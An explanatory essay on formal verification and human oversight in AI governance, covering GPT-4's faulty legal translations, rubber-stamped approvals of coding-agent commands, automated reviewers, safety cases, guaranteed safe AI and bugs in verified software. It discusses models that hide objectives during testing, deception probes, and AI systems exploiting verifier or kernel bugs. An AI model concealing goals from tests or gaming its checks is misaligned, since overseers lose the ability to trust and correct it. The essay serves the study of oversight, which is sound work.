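Translators of legal duties have few worked examples to follow. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking. Those at the level of regulatory duties were almost entirely regulations and background material, with very little use of formal methods. Language models could do much of the translation, but they can introduce errors that nobody notices.

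In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into executable logic. He ran the code, asked for corrections where he saw a mistake, and eventually accepted all four translations. Three were wrong, which he discovered only while preparing the paper.

The first rule was that people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. GPT-4's code applied this duty to everyone. In three of its four test cases, the person should leave, so most of the results looked right. The fourth person, Alice, wore a tie and wasn't blond, and Wiles overlooked that the code wrongly required her to leave too.

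Another rule required a secretary to write down any action that a manager was obliged to perform. The code checked whether the action was on a list of managers' duties but not whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had written in a comment that one test should produce no obligation because Dave was not a manager, but the test produced one anyway.

The last faulty translation concerned a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude. A satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away, so the code would wrongly report a violation.

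In this small study, one person judged four rules in one session with a model from January 2024. Wiles expects newer models to translate better, and we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from the rate of three errors in four. The type of error is more informative than the rate. All three faulty programs ran and looked plausible. A proof assistant would not have helped, because it would have proved things about the wrong rule. The vacuous rule about document access that a language model wrote for Moon and Varshney escaped notice in a similar way.

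The best protection is probably a set of test cases that the rule should reject, written by someone who hasn't seen the translation. For the two-approvals rule, these would include a release that Amara approved twice and one that Ben approved after building it. The test cases need checking too, since Wiles missed the first error despite having a case that exposed it.

Sometimes a law has no single correct translation. Wiles recalls a 2017 case in which a missing comma in Maine's overtime law decided an appeal, and a dairy then paid its drivers $5 million. A programmer who had translated that law into code before the case would have chosen one of its two readings, probably without noticing the other.

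### Does a recorded approval show that anyone reviewed anything?

Suppose the translation is correct, and the bank's log shows that its loan officer, Farah, approved 200 of version 7's recommendations on Tuesday. The log has her name, the time and the hash of each file, but it would have the same entries if she had clicked "approve" every time without reading.

This happened on a huge scale in American mortgage lending. To foreclose on a home through the courts, lenders commonly filed a sworn statement about the loan from someone who claimed personal knowledge of it. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed these statements for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in a Maine case in June 2010 that he did not know what they said beyond the borrower's name, the figures and whether he had authority to sign. He also testified that he did not sign in front of the notary. He said he signed as many as 10,000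 foreclosure documents a month, which is about one a minute in a 40-hour week. A program that checked for a signature, a date and a notary's stamp would have accepted the statements, because they had all three.

AI companies now publish figures on a similar problem with coding agents, which often ask the user for permission before running a command. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands. But plans also give people more to disagree with, and that could explain some of the difference.

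A high approval rate does not by itself prove careless review. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's coding agent sends requests to a second AI agent for review, the reviewer approves about 99% of them. The same reviewer rejected 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. Measuring the quality of review requires knowing which requests should have been rejected.

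Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

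The company used these results to justify a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who might do better. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the automated reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer couldn't replace Farah anyway, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee a high-risk system.

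People also stop reviewing by giving permission in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python program. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. A log might accurately record that the user authorised each resulting command, even though the user never looked at any of them.

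Careful reading doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions help, but radiologists often followed wrong ones even with the images in front of them. The bank could make Farah record her own decision before the screen shows version 7's recommendation. A monitor can enforce that order, but Farah would then have to assess every application from scratch.

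### Reading times, planted errors and second reviews

A minimum reading time is the easiest remedy to enforce. The laboratory could add a condition to its approval formula, so that an approval counts only if the approver opened the risk assessment at least twenty minutes earlier. But this checks only when someone opened the file, so Amara could open it, go to lunch and approve it when she returns. Reading times are more useful as evidence of failure. If she approved a 300-page assessment forty seconds after opening it, she didn't read it. A minimum would also have slowed Stephan from one signature a minute to three an hour, if the software had made him open the documents one at a time. His employer would then have had to hire more signers or file fewer cases.

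Planting errors in reviewers' work measures how often they catch problems of a known kind. The bank could add fabricated loan files containing obvious mistakes to Farah's work and count how many she rejects. If she catches 18 out of 20, her estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. This result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, which may be much easier to spot than an honest applicant whom version 7 has misjudged. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, or pay more attention because they expect them.

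If the laboratory plants a dangerous model version to test its approvers and two people approve it, the approval formula permits its release. The release tool therefore has to block planted versions even if they are approved, and the log has to mark them as tests without revealing this to the approvers in advance. Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

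In sampled re-review, a second person reassesses a random sample of Farah's real approvals without seeing her decisions or notes. If 5% of the approvals are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong approval. If the second reviewer recognises only half of the wrong ones, the bank needs a sample of 119 for the same chance of finding one. Re-review measures agreement, and two people can agree because they make the same mistake. If both trust version 7's income estimates, neither will notice when those are wrong. Comparing approved loans with later defaults would add evidence that doesn't depend on either reviewer, but it can take years and provides no evidence about applicants the bank wrongly refused.

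The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse the cases in which people override an AI system. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, can mean either that the system is good or that the overseer is inattentive. To tell which, the bank also needs to know how often version 7 is wrong, which it could estimate from the re-reviewed sample. If the second reviewer finds errors in 5% of the recommendations and Farah has overridden 0.1%, she is missing most of the errors.

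## Whether a risk assessment is adequate

Planted errors work for loan files because the bank knows the right answer to each one, but nobody knows the right answer for Dana's risk assessment of version 7. Still, whether the assessment is "adequate" involves at least four separate questions, and software can help answer each.

| Question | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
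| Does the assessment list the hazards that matter? | Every hazard in a catalogue, and every type of incident on record, has an entry | Whether both lists omit something serious |
| Does the evidence support each claim? | Each claim has a test result for the right file, and the statistics are correct | Whether the test measures what the claim is about |
| Is the assessment's picture of the world accurate enough? | Logged use matches the assumed use | Whether unlogged and future use will match it too |
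| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The estimate is below a limit, and a named person accepted it | Whether the limit is right |

Checking one list of hazards against another is easy, but it won't catch a hazard missing from both. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) wants the argument for safety to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no new information would overturn it. An assessor can search hard for such information but can't prove that none is left.

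Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a statistical rule for test evidence. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Suppose version 7 gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions. Its rate of dangerous answers is then probably below one in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day if customers ask a million questions a day. A program can do this calculation and reject any claim that the result doesn't support. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the customers' questions, and someone has to judge whether they do.

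Conditions can also change after the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. Once other motorists get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old failure rate would no longer apply. The laboratory can monitor for some such changes. If Dana assumed that customers would ask version 7 about bills, software can raise an alarm when many medical questions appear in the logs. It can't do so if a customer connects version 7 to a hospital's prescribing system and keeps those logs private.

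Software can answer only part of the last question, whether the risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a *societal risk curve*, which caps the yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. Software can compare Dana's estimates with the curve, but people have to choose the curve, and version 7 may harm people who don't profit from it. The curve is a proxy for acceptable risk, like the robustness threshold for the AI Act. Even the UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, presents its guide to inspectors as support for their judgement.

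### Safety cases

Hazardous industries bring these questions together in a *safety case*. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for version 7 might start from the claim that the model is safe enough to release to banks. It would divide that claim into smaller ones, such as "version 7 can't help a novice make a pathogen", and then divide those until each rests on evidence.

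*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. The paper argues that AI developers have borrowed the name without enough of the method, because their safety cases mostly argue, once the model is finished, that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout its design, and flight tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. The criticism is fair, but AI developers can't fully copy engine makers, because nobody understands a large model nearly as well as engine makers understand why their parts hold together.

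### A valid argument with a false premise

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, considered writing the argument in a formal language so that a machine could check it. Suppose Dana writes, "Version 7 scored only 8% on our biology test, so it can't give a novice serious help with making a pathogen." Lean would reject this step, because Dana hasn't said how the score relates to the conclusion. She has to add a premise:

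1. Any model that can give a novice serious help scores at least 20% on the test.
2. Version 7 scored 8%.
3. Therefore, version 7 can't give a novice serious help.

In symbols, for every model m:

helps(m) ⇒ score(m) ≥ 20

score(version 7) = 8

therefore, not helps(version 7)

This argument is *valid*: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and Lean will confirm that. But suppose the testers asked each question once and gave the model no tools. A customer lets version 7 search the scientific literature and make ten attempts, and it then gives excellent help. The second premise is still true, because version 7 did score 8%. The first is false, because version 7 is itself a model that can help and scores below 20%. An argument is *sound* only if it is valid and all its premises are true, so this one is valid but unsound, and its conclusion is wrong. (This is not the same as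 the soundness of a verifier.)

Formalising the argument was still useful, because Dana had to write down the premise that a biologist would want to dispute. Real safety cases have gaps of this kind. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline of a safety case for an AI system because it supports the claim of "no risk" of new cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them. Lean would detect such a gap, but it would also let Dana fill it with the premise "any model that scores 8% is harmless".

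In his lecture slides, Rushby (2017) distinguishes reasoning steps from evidential steps. A *reasoning step* uses logic to get from premises to a conclusion. An *evidential step* uses evidence about the world to support a premise, and people have to weigh that evidence. If it passes some threshold of credibility, the premise counts as true in the logic. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* adds that formal verification usually takes its premises as given, while a safety case must also justify the belief that they are true of the actual system.

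The threshold can conceal a lot of uncertainty. If a safety case rests on 20 independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The checker's output does not reflect how certain the premises are. People writing a safety case should therefore record how confident they are in each premise, and check whether the conclusion still holds if one or two are false.

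It is unclear whether formal safety cases are worth the effort. The assurance researcher Patrick Graydon has questioned whether they are, partly because only people who can read formal logic can follow them. This is a serious drawback. Rushby writes in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that a safety case is for communication as well as reasoning, and communication requires people to understand the argument well enough to challenge it. The biologist who could refute Dana's first premise may not know Lean. The laboratory can reduce this problem by keeping an English version next to the formal one. But if most bad safety cases fail because of false premises rather than faulty logic, a checker would miss most of them.

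### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a hot air pipe had ignited escaped fuel. The fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

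The Military Aviation Authority's manual explains several of its false premises:

| Premise in the safety case | The facts |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in that part of the aircraft | That part had no such system |
| The hot pipe operated only while the engines were starting | It routinely operated throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the pipe | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
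| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

If true, the first premise would have been a good reason to worry less about fire. The manual suggests that it may have discouraged people from thinking further about the hazard. The safety case also failed to identify that fuel could escape from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and get in again near the hot pipe, although crews had already seen this happen.

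The fire hazard from the pipe was listed as H73. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

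A simple program could have blocked the sign-off while hazards remained open, which might have made someone look at H73 again. But the program would have passed H73 once the project team had rated it "tolerable". Software could also have compared the predicted leaks with the maintenance records, if anyone had connected the two. To discover that the fire suppression system didn't exist, somebody had to look at the aircraft or ask the people who maintained it. Haddon-Cave recalls in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and few there knew about it.

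The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". He also complains that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance, and warns that huge diagrams of arguments create a "false comfort in complexity". A long formal proof could easily give the same false comfort to people who can't read it.

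He still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the people who operate a system help to write them, that they be short, and that the ministry rename them "risk cases" so that authors look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to put much more of the argument into mathematics. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

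- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. If it can't prove this outright, it may instead prove a limit on the probability of failure.

For example, an AI system might plan how to run an electricity grid. The world model describes the physics of the power lines and allows demand to take any value in a certain range. The specification requires the voltage to stay within limits. The verifier accepts a plan only if it comes with a proof that the voltage stays within limits for every demand in the range.

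Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide this level of confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for errors in its engineers' calculations.

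The main objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, is that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that they spend their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Other critics point to the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but their proof covered only the program, and the landing also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere.

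The verifier can check each output without examining the model that produced it, so the grid planner can be opaque if each plan comes with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds's further objection, that even small AI models are far too large to verify, therefore mostly does not apply to the proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about the world model and gave three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the real system will meet the specification with probability at least:

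(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. The formula is correct if ε holds at every step, whatever has happened before, but someone has to justify the value of ε with evidence, because no verifier can prove it. An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find plans for which the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary situations could be far too low.

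They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models are possible, but this inference is weak.

An agent can make a rough plan, observe what happens and correct its mistakes without having a model accurate enough to prove anything. It also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome.

They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is useful, just as it was useful to make Dana write down her premise. But explicit assumptions can still be false, as those in the Nimrod safety case were.

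Defenders of the approach have since added that a world model needs to be cautious rather than exact. The grid model only needs a range that contains the real demand, because a proof for the whole range also covers the real case. This answers critics who assume that a useful model must simulate everything. But a very cautious model rejects almost every plan, so the approach's value in each application depends on how many useful plans remain.

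The argument over DNA shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a related proposal that machines for making DNA should prove each sequence safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders answered that a narrower check might be enough, because a virus can't infect anyone if none of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell. But a sequence can be dangerous in other ways, such as by letting bacteria produce a toxin. It would be better to let the machine make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Software can enforce that rule exactly, because it is a structural property, and the board becomes responsible for judging the biology.

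The main objection therefore still holds, because the hardest part of establishing adequacy becomes getting the world model and the specification right. The approach may still be useful. Defenders say it suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but concede that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. AI systems now write long proofs, so the verifier is becoming the easy component. The laboratory might realistically get a guarantee for a narrow tool that uses version 7, but not for version 7 as a general assistant.

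### What tests of behaviour can't establish

Dana could improve her biology test by giving the model tools and more attempts, but such improvements help less if the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that such rules increasingly presuppose evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives and won't escape control.

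Tests can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough. They can't prove that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout testing gives the same results as a model without one (the identical-records argument). Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

Their argument is convincing about proof, but tests can still provide evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that version 7 has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would get through all the tests half the time. A model without one always passes. If version 7 passes, the probability of a hidden objective falls to:

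(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

If a model with a hidden objective would always pass the tests, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many the laboratory runs. The value of the tests depends on how well such a model can hide its objective, which is very hard to measure.

How much the laws demand is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu infer what evidence each document presupposes, and accept that a company may technically comply with a law using its own documentation. Their comparison shows a gap between the claims in these rules and what outside auditors can check. It does not show that anyone has a legal duty to prove that hidden objectives are absent.

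Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internal workings as well. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, though, such a probe raises about 100 false alarms for each deception it catches. Researchers also need known examples of deception to train a probe, and a hidden objective may not resemble them. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone. Outside auditors also usually lack the access to try them.

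### What acceptance adds

Someone has to accept or reject Dana's assessment. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". When Amara signs, the laboratory has permission to go ahead and knows who is responsible, but her signature doesn't make the biology test any better. Tan applies the same point to specifications, where a recorded approval of the formal version of a requirement doesn't prove that it captures what people wanted.

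Tan tested his framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which he divided into 17 units of work. For each unit, he decided in advance whether AI would take part, what evidence was necessary and what would happen if the evidence fell short. An AI system wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt.

The calculated stresses also looked good. But such calculations divide the part into a mesh of small pieces, and engineers trust the results only if a finer mesh gives nearly the same numbers. There wasn't enough evidence that it did, so the process referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. Tan led the study himself and doesn't claim that it shows the wing part is safe.

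The laboratory could adopt the same rule and send a good score with weak evidence to a named expert instead of counting it as a pass. The expert would have to record a decision and a reason, and the release tool would have to wait for both. Unfinished work on the Nimrod's hazards was also labelled, as "open", but nobody stopped the sign-off because of it.

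## How a valid proof can leave a system unprotected

People have to judge a risk assessment, but software can check approvals, and the laboratory can prove that its software does so correctly. Suppose a program called the *release gate* evaluates the approval formula whenever someone requests a release, and a Lean proof shows that the gate permits a release only if the formula is true. Even if the proof is valid, version 7 could still reach customers with one approval or none, because a release depends on much more than the gate.

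### What the proof rests on

The proof about the gate, like any proof, depends on a trusted base that nobody has proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides this base into the specification, the verification tools (including the compiler and the build system) and whatever the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. The laboratory's trusted base includes the approval formula, the directory of staff accounts, the web page that turns a click into an approval event, the script that uploads the file, Lean itself and the server.

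*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term *verification boundary* for the interface between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. The laboratory's gate is inside this boundary, and its upload script is outside. Some projects publish what they trust. For example, the Ethereum Foundation lists the theorem statements, any axioms and the tools that translate code into Lean for one of its verification projects.

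Developers can move the boundary between what is proved and what is trusted. In 2009, seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had a proof only that its C code matched its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that did this work, later proofs cover the binary code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But a proof about binary code needs a mathematical description of the processor's instructions, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

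Even a small trusted base can take a lot of reading. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that the proofs about Signal's encryption run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor description. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people have to make sure the trusted lines are correct. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

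### Five places where a gap can open

A valid proof can leave the laboratory unprotected if the specification is wrong, the model is wrong, the unproved code around the gate is faulty, the tools are faulty, or nobody reruns the proof after a change.

A wrong specification can look right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:

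n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but isn't the one people wanted is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who heard only that the papers came with Lean code could easily assume so.

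The definitions behind a statement matter as much as its wording. The machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The laboratory's formula fits on one line, but its meaning depends on how the software defines "stands", "author" and "met".

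A model can be wrong because it omits something that matters. The confidentiality proof for seL4 excludes timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take, so developers have to investigate those by experiment. The laboratory's model also omits time, because it treats a release as a single event. If the upload takes twenty minutes and Amara withdraws her approval after five, the gate has already permitted the release, so customers still get the file.

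Proof checkers can be faulty too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the invalid proof, an error that de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces to a missing check in Lean's kernel. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false". Since anything follows from a falsehood, the same bug could have led Lean to accept a proof of the laboratory's invariant for a gate that lets everything through. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that newer versions no longer had.

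*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now ship with Lean. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under an expert's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, but the new checker still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Lean also includes a version written in another programming language. A bug would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. The laboratory should probably use several checkers if an AI system writes its proofs, because a system that searches hard for any proof the kernel accepts may find a bug that a person would never hit by accident.

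### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The classic evidence about unproved code comes from a 2017 study in which Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. All three are *distributed systems*, programs that run on several servers and keep the servers' data consistent even if some servers crash. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the programs while duplicating and reordering network messages, interrupting disk writes and causing system errors. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

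They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Around the verified core, where it meets the network, the disk and the computer's memory | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A test program for Chapar checked a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed |
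| Verified protocols, the rules by which servers agree | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs around the core could make servers crash or hang. In one of them, code generated from a verified function in Verdi ran out of memory after a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function did what its specification required, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

The study supports both enthusiasts and sceptics of verification. The researchers spent more than eight months on the project, searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. In a sample of a year's bug reports for four unverified systems in real use, 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component can violate its intended property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake,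 in the specification or the verifier, hides it. In code outside the boundary, one mistake is enough. Verdi's backup bug could lose a company's data even though the protocol was correct.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs around its verified core. That fits the idea that verifying more of a system helps, though one system is weak evidence.

IronFleet's specification bug suggests testing a specification by disabling the code that enforces a rule and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't contain the rule. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's servers correctly carried it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers already knew this and didn't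 regard it as a bug, since their definition of correctness left the matter open. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The laboratory could run the same test by deleting the part of its gate that stops authors from approving their own work.

The researchers also built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests focus on the places where verified and unverified parts meet, typically a few hundred lines of code. For the laboratory, these would be the upload script and the page that records approvals.

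### Thirteen vulnerabilities in verified cryptography

Verified code has since moved from prototypes into products. Libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, supply code to projects at Google and to the messaging service Signal. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre*, which calls the company CE Labs, reports 13 vulnerabilities in the libraries. Nine were in unverified code. One of these handled byte order inconsistently across processors and caused decryption failures in Signal. Another let a counter return to zero without an error, so hpke-rs could reuse numbers that must never repeat.

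The other four were in specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard that stores some numbers in compressed form, using d bits each. To decompress a stored value x, software multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor and then round down, which the brackets ⌊ ⌋ indicate:

- Correct rule: ⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋
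- Cryspen's specification: ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the rule for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. When d is 4, the specification turns a stored 0 into 104.

Cryspen's program used the correct rule, so this mistake did not by itself harm users. The program and the specification give different answers, so nobody could have completed a proof that they match, although Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) argues that completed proofs would have shown the program to be correct against the wrong definition. An honest attempt would have failed and exposed the constant. The mistake went unnoticed because the build system accepted the relevant part of the proof without checking it.

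Another proof had a false step that went undetected in the same way. It stated that all 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, fit in a single bit. The proof's file was on a list of slow files, which the build system accepted unchecked by default. The project's status page listed the file's correctness as "yes", although Symbolic Software found nothing in the project's automated tests that turned full checking on.

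Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises. Any of them could occur in the laboratory's release process with the gate's proof in place:

| Type of failure | What it might look like at the laboratory |
|---|---|
| The platform behaves differently from the model | The backup server's clock runs two days slow, so the gate accepts approvals that are past the ten-day limit |
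| Code that uses the verified part omits a check or mishandles an error | An emergency release script uploads files without calling the gate |
| The specification is consistent but omits a rule that real use requires | The formula doesn't bar authors, so Ben approves his own work |
| Code that joins verified parts together mixes something up | The upload script sends the gate the hash of one file and publishes another |
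| The specification or proof itself is wrong, often because nobody runs the check | An engineer changes the gate, the build skips its slow proof, and the dashboard still shows "verified" |

The laboratory can restore complete mediation by giving the upload password only to the gate, so the emergency script no longer works. It can prevent skipped proofs by installing a version of the gate only after Lean has checked that exact version.

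### The developer's reply and the comparison with Amazon

Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), appeared in February, before Kobeissi expanded the study to 13 vulnerabilities. Bhargavan writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the company documents which modules those are, and that the rest needs careful review and testing. Several bugs had turned up in libcrux, then a pre-release library, but none so far in its verified code, and he invited people to look for some there.

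He also describes the record of HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources, and a compiler added 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the library's specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code. The pattern is much the same as in the 2017 study, and it supports Bhargavan's claim that verification lets reviewers concentrate on a small part of a library.

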